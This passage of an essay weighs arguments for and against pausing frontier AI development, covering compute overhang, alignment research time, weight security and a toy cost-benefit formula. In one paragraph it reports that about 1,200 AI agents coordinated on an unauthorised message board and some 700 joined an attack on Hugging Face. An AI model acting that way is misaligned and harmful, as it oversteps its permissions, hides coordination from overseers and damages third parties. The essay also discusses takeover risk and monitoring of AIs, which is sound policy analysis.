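The calculation counts only people alive now. Bostrom once argued that if future generations count equally, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction could justify even a delay of 10 million years. Matthew Barnett rejects that argument, partly because it treats people alive today as replaceable. The two could disagree about this and still reach the same decision about a pause of a year or two.

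A pause like Hendrycks's also wouldn't stop all medical progress from AI, since narrow models such as AlphaFold would be exempt. According to Constantin, Hendrycks said that leading companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, because their revenue comes from coding. But general models help medical researchers too, and better ones would presumably help more.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. The forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investors would lose interest and that restarting would be difficult. Matthew Barnett cites Germany's three-month suspension of some nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out. He also thinks officials might keep extending a pause if companies had to prove their systems safe, because nobody could meet that standard.

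Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely because people won't forget about a technology that could do so much for them. Demand for AI is far stronger than demand for cloning or, in Germany, for nuclear power, so she is probably right that investors won't forget about it. Her argument is weaker if the stop depends on a safety standard that nobody can meet. A pause could instead expire unless governments voted to renew it, but then it might end before anyone was ready.

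### Whether a pause would backfire

Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Her first reason was that researchers learn to make AI safe by testing ideas on real systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she thinks most of their theories from that time proved of little use. A pause would have limited them to studying models no stronger than GPT-4.

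Critics answered that the failure of the old theories doesn't show that the newer methods will work on much more capable systems. Her argument is also weaker now than in 2023, because researchers have much more to study. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers limited to the models of December 2026 would still have bad behaviour to explain for some time.

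Her argument does support pausing as late as is safe, when the models are most informative. Some people would wait for human-level AI, which could also help with the research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, disagrees because governments would have to recognise the right moment, and companies would be under the most pressure to continue just as their AI became able to do the work of their best staff.

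Belrose also expected work to move underground or abroad. Companies could rent computers in countries without a pause, and the least cautious researchers might move there. Heninger replied that industries don't move so easily, because a cluster of skilled people, investors and suppliers is hard to rebuild. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but in his view the best research stayed in the West.

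Belrose is right that if only one country paused AI development, it would continue elsewhere. China already has strong companies and doesn't need researchers to emigrate from California. If the United States and China paused together, a company would have few good places left to train a frontier model, and it would still need thousands of chips. Belrose doubted that enough countries would ever agree. Manheim objected that few advocates wanted the temporary national pause she was attacking. She replied that calling a pause the first step towards a treaty doesn't make the treaty happen.

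### Compute overhang

Her remaining argument was that AI would improve suddenly when the pause ended. A compute overhang is available computing power that a rule or something else prevents developers from using for training. When the rule ends, they can use all of it at once.

Suppose the compute available for the largest training run doubles every year, and better methods also double what developers can do with each unit of compute every year. Training power then grows fourfold a year, from 1 at the start to 4 after one year and 16 after two. Now suppose governments hold training at 1 for two years.

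| What happens during and after the pause | Training power when the pause ends |
|---|---|
| Chips and methods both keep improving, and the limit ends at once | Jumps from 1 to 16 |
| Only chips keep improving, and the limit ends at once | Jumps from 1 to 4 |
| Neither improves | Stays at 1 |
| Both improve, but the limit then rises fourfold a year | Reaches 4 after a further year and 16 after two |

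In the top row, the pause doesn't delay the most powerful system. It still arrives after two years, but nobody has had a year to learn from a system at level 4. In the bottom row, the most powerful system arrives two years late, and people still see the step in between.

The top row is an extreme case. Engineers would struggle to make a training run sixteen times larger in one step, and some improvements would never happen without large experiments. Companies that couldn't train might also buy fewer chips. But they would still need many to serve customers, which Hendrycks's pause would allow, so much of the hardware would accumulate.

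Belrose pointed out that most proposals for a pause did not cover the development of better hardware. She doubted that governments would lift a limit carefully, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and companies would be demanding an immediate end. Her worry is a good reason to include chips in a pause and to decide in advance the schedule for lifting it, but a weaker reason to reject any pause. A hardware overhang can cancel the delay, but it can't by itself make AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. A pause would do net harm only if the sudden jump when it ended were more dangerous than the extra time was useful.

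### "Pause to do what?"

In September 2026, Senator Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in support of an immediate pause. Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. A pause might be important later, he wrote, but people who want one should be able to answer the question "Pause to do what?" Tech Times UK reports that he would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better and better AI. Its purpose would be to ensure that the AIs about to start the explosion were well monitored, had acceptable goals and could pass those goals on to their successors. He also warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a global pause.

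Advocates of delay usually say it would buy time for alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, makes this case in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), an essay for Time magazine in October. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He doesn't claim the number is precise, and chose it because several basic disagreements about AI remain open. He wants to pause now because he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

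In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving is more specific about what researchers would do with more time. He thinks the companies' plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence that their methods will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He wants researchers to try a much wider range of theoretical and experimental approaches, including neglected ones. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI doing some of the work.

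Irving makes a good case that governments need to decide under uncertainty. The case for a particular risk figure is weaker, since an open disagreement is compatible with a risk of 5 per cent as well as 50. Irving's argument also implies that a pause would be harder to end, because if nobody can settle the important disagreements before superintelligence exists, governments will have to lift the pause while experts are still arguing.

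A pause to improve security would have a clearer end point. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the American companies would have to keep racing even if their own models were behaving dangerously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers continue at full speed.

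A company could tell fairly well whether its weights were secure by hiring people to try to steal them. Christiano's plan for alignment is less definite. He thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to work, and hopes that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

Governments could also use the time to build institutions. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wants shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Somebody has to write those thresholds and train the auditors, but people may not do this work until they feel the need for it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."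 The two researchers agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty.

The clearest benefit of delay may be time to adapt. Replacing encryption or a power grid's control equipment takes months or years, and a pause would give defenders that time to prepare for abilities that no model has yet. For abilities that the leading models already have, a pause would help only if it also stopped other developers from catching up. If open-weight developers could still reach the current frontier, a hospital would have the same few months to prepare as it would without a pause.

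### A simple comparison

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether to pause, because they put different numbers on the same few quantities. Let the death of everyone alive count as a loss of 100. Call the chance of that happening without a pause *p*, and suppose each year of delay removes a share *s* of the remaining risk. A year of delay costs *c* in lost benefits, and the enforcement has a chance *a* of producing a permanent worldwide tyranny, which also counts as 100. A pause of *T* years is then worth

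100 × *p* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*T*] − *T* × *c* − 100 × *a*

The next table uses a five-year pause. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Case | *p* | *s* | *c* | *a* | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 1% | 8.2 | 1.5 | +6.7 |
| AI is much safer | 2% | 10% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Delay teaches people little | 20% | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
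| Much larger benefits forgone | 20% | 10% | 0.75 | 1% | 8.2 | 4.8 | +3.4 |
| Enforcement is easier to abuse | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 8.2 | 10.5 | −2.3 |

Of the four quantities, the yearly cost matters least, although the fourth row assumes that AI would prevent every death. Changing any one of the other three can reverse the answer. Grace calls the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of under-regulation, which is true in the starting case but not in the last row.

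Belrose's estimates explain her opposition. She put the risk of extinction from alignment failure at 1 to 2 per cent, and the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent. On those figures, a pause would do far more harm than good even if it removed all the risk from AI. With Irving's figure of 50 per cent and the other numbers from the starting case, the pause would be worth 19. Belrose and Patel would also make *s* negative for a pause that starts now, because they think it would increase the risk from AI.

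The formula assumes that enforcement is equally intrusive every year, but it would become more intrusive over time. In the starting case, the first year of delay reduces the expected loss by 2.0, the second by 1.8 and the seventh by about 1.1. Suppose that monitoring large data centres adds a 0.1 per cent risk of tyranny each year, and monitoring home computers adds 1 per cent. Including lost benefits, the harm from a year of delay is then 0.2 at first and 1.1 later. If inspectors had to start monitoring homes in the seventh year, the harm from that year of delay would slightly outweigh the benefit. A person can therefore support a pause of a few years and oppose an indefinite one without contradiction.

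Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, similarly thinks the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold back considerably as AI became very powerful, even though people alive today would lose out.

Governments can prepare for a pause before they settle on the numbers. Peter Barnett argues that tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them would keep a later halt possible at relatively small cost. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that new evidence will show that the starting case is right, and that governments would never pause without it. Being able to pause would then be worth a tenth of 6.7, or 0.67, before subtracting the cost of preparing and the expected harm from a later government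 misusing the chip registers. The risk of misuse is lower if the registers cover only large clusters.
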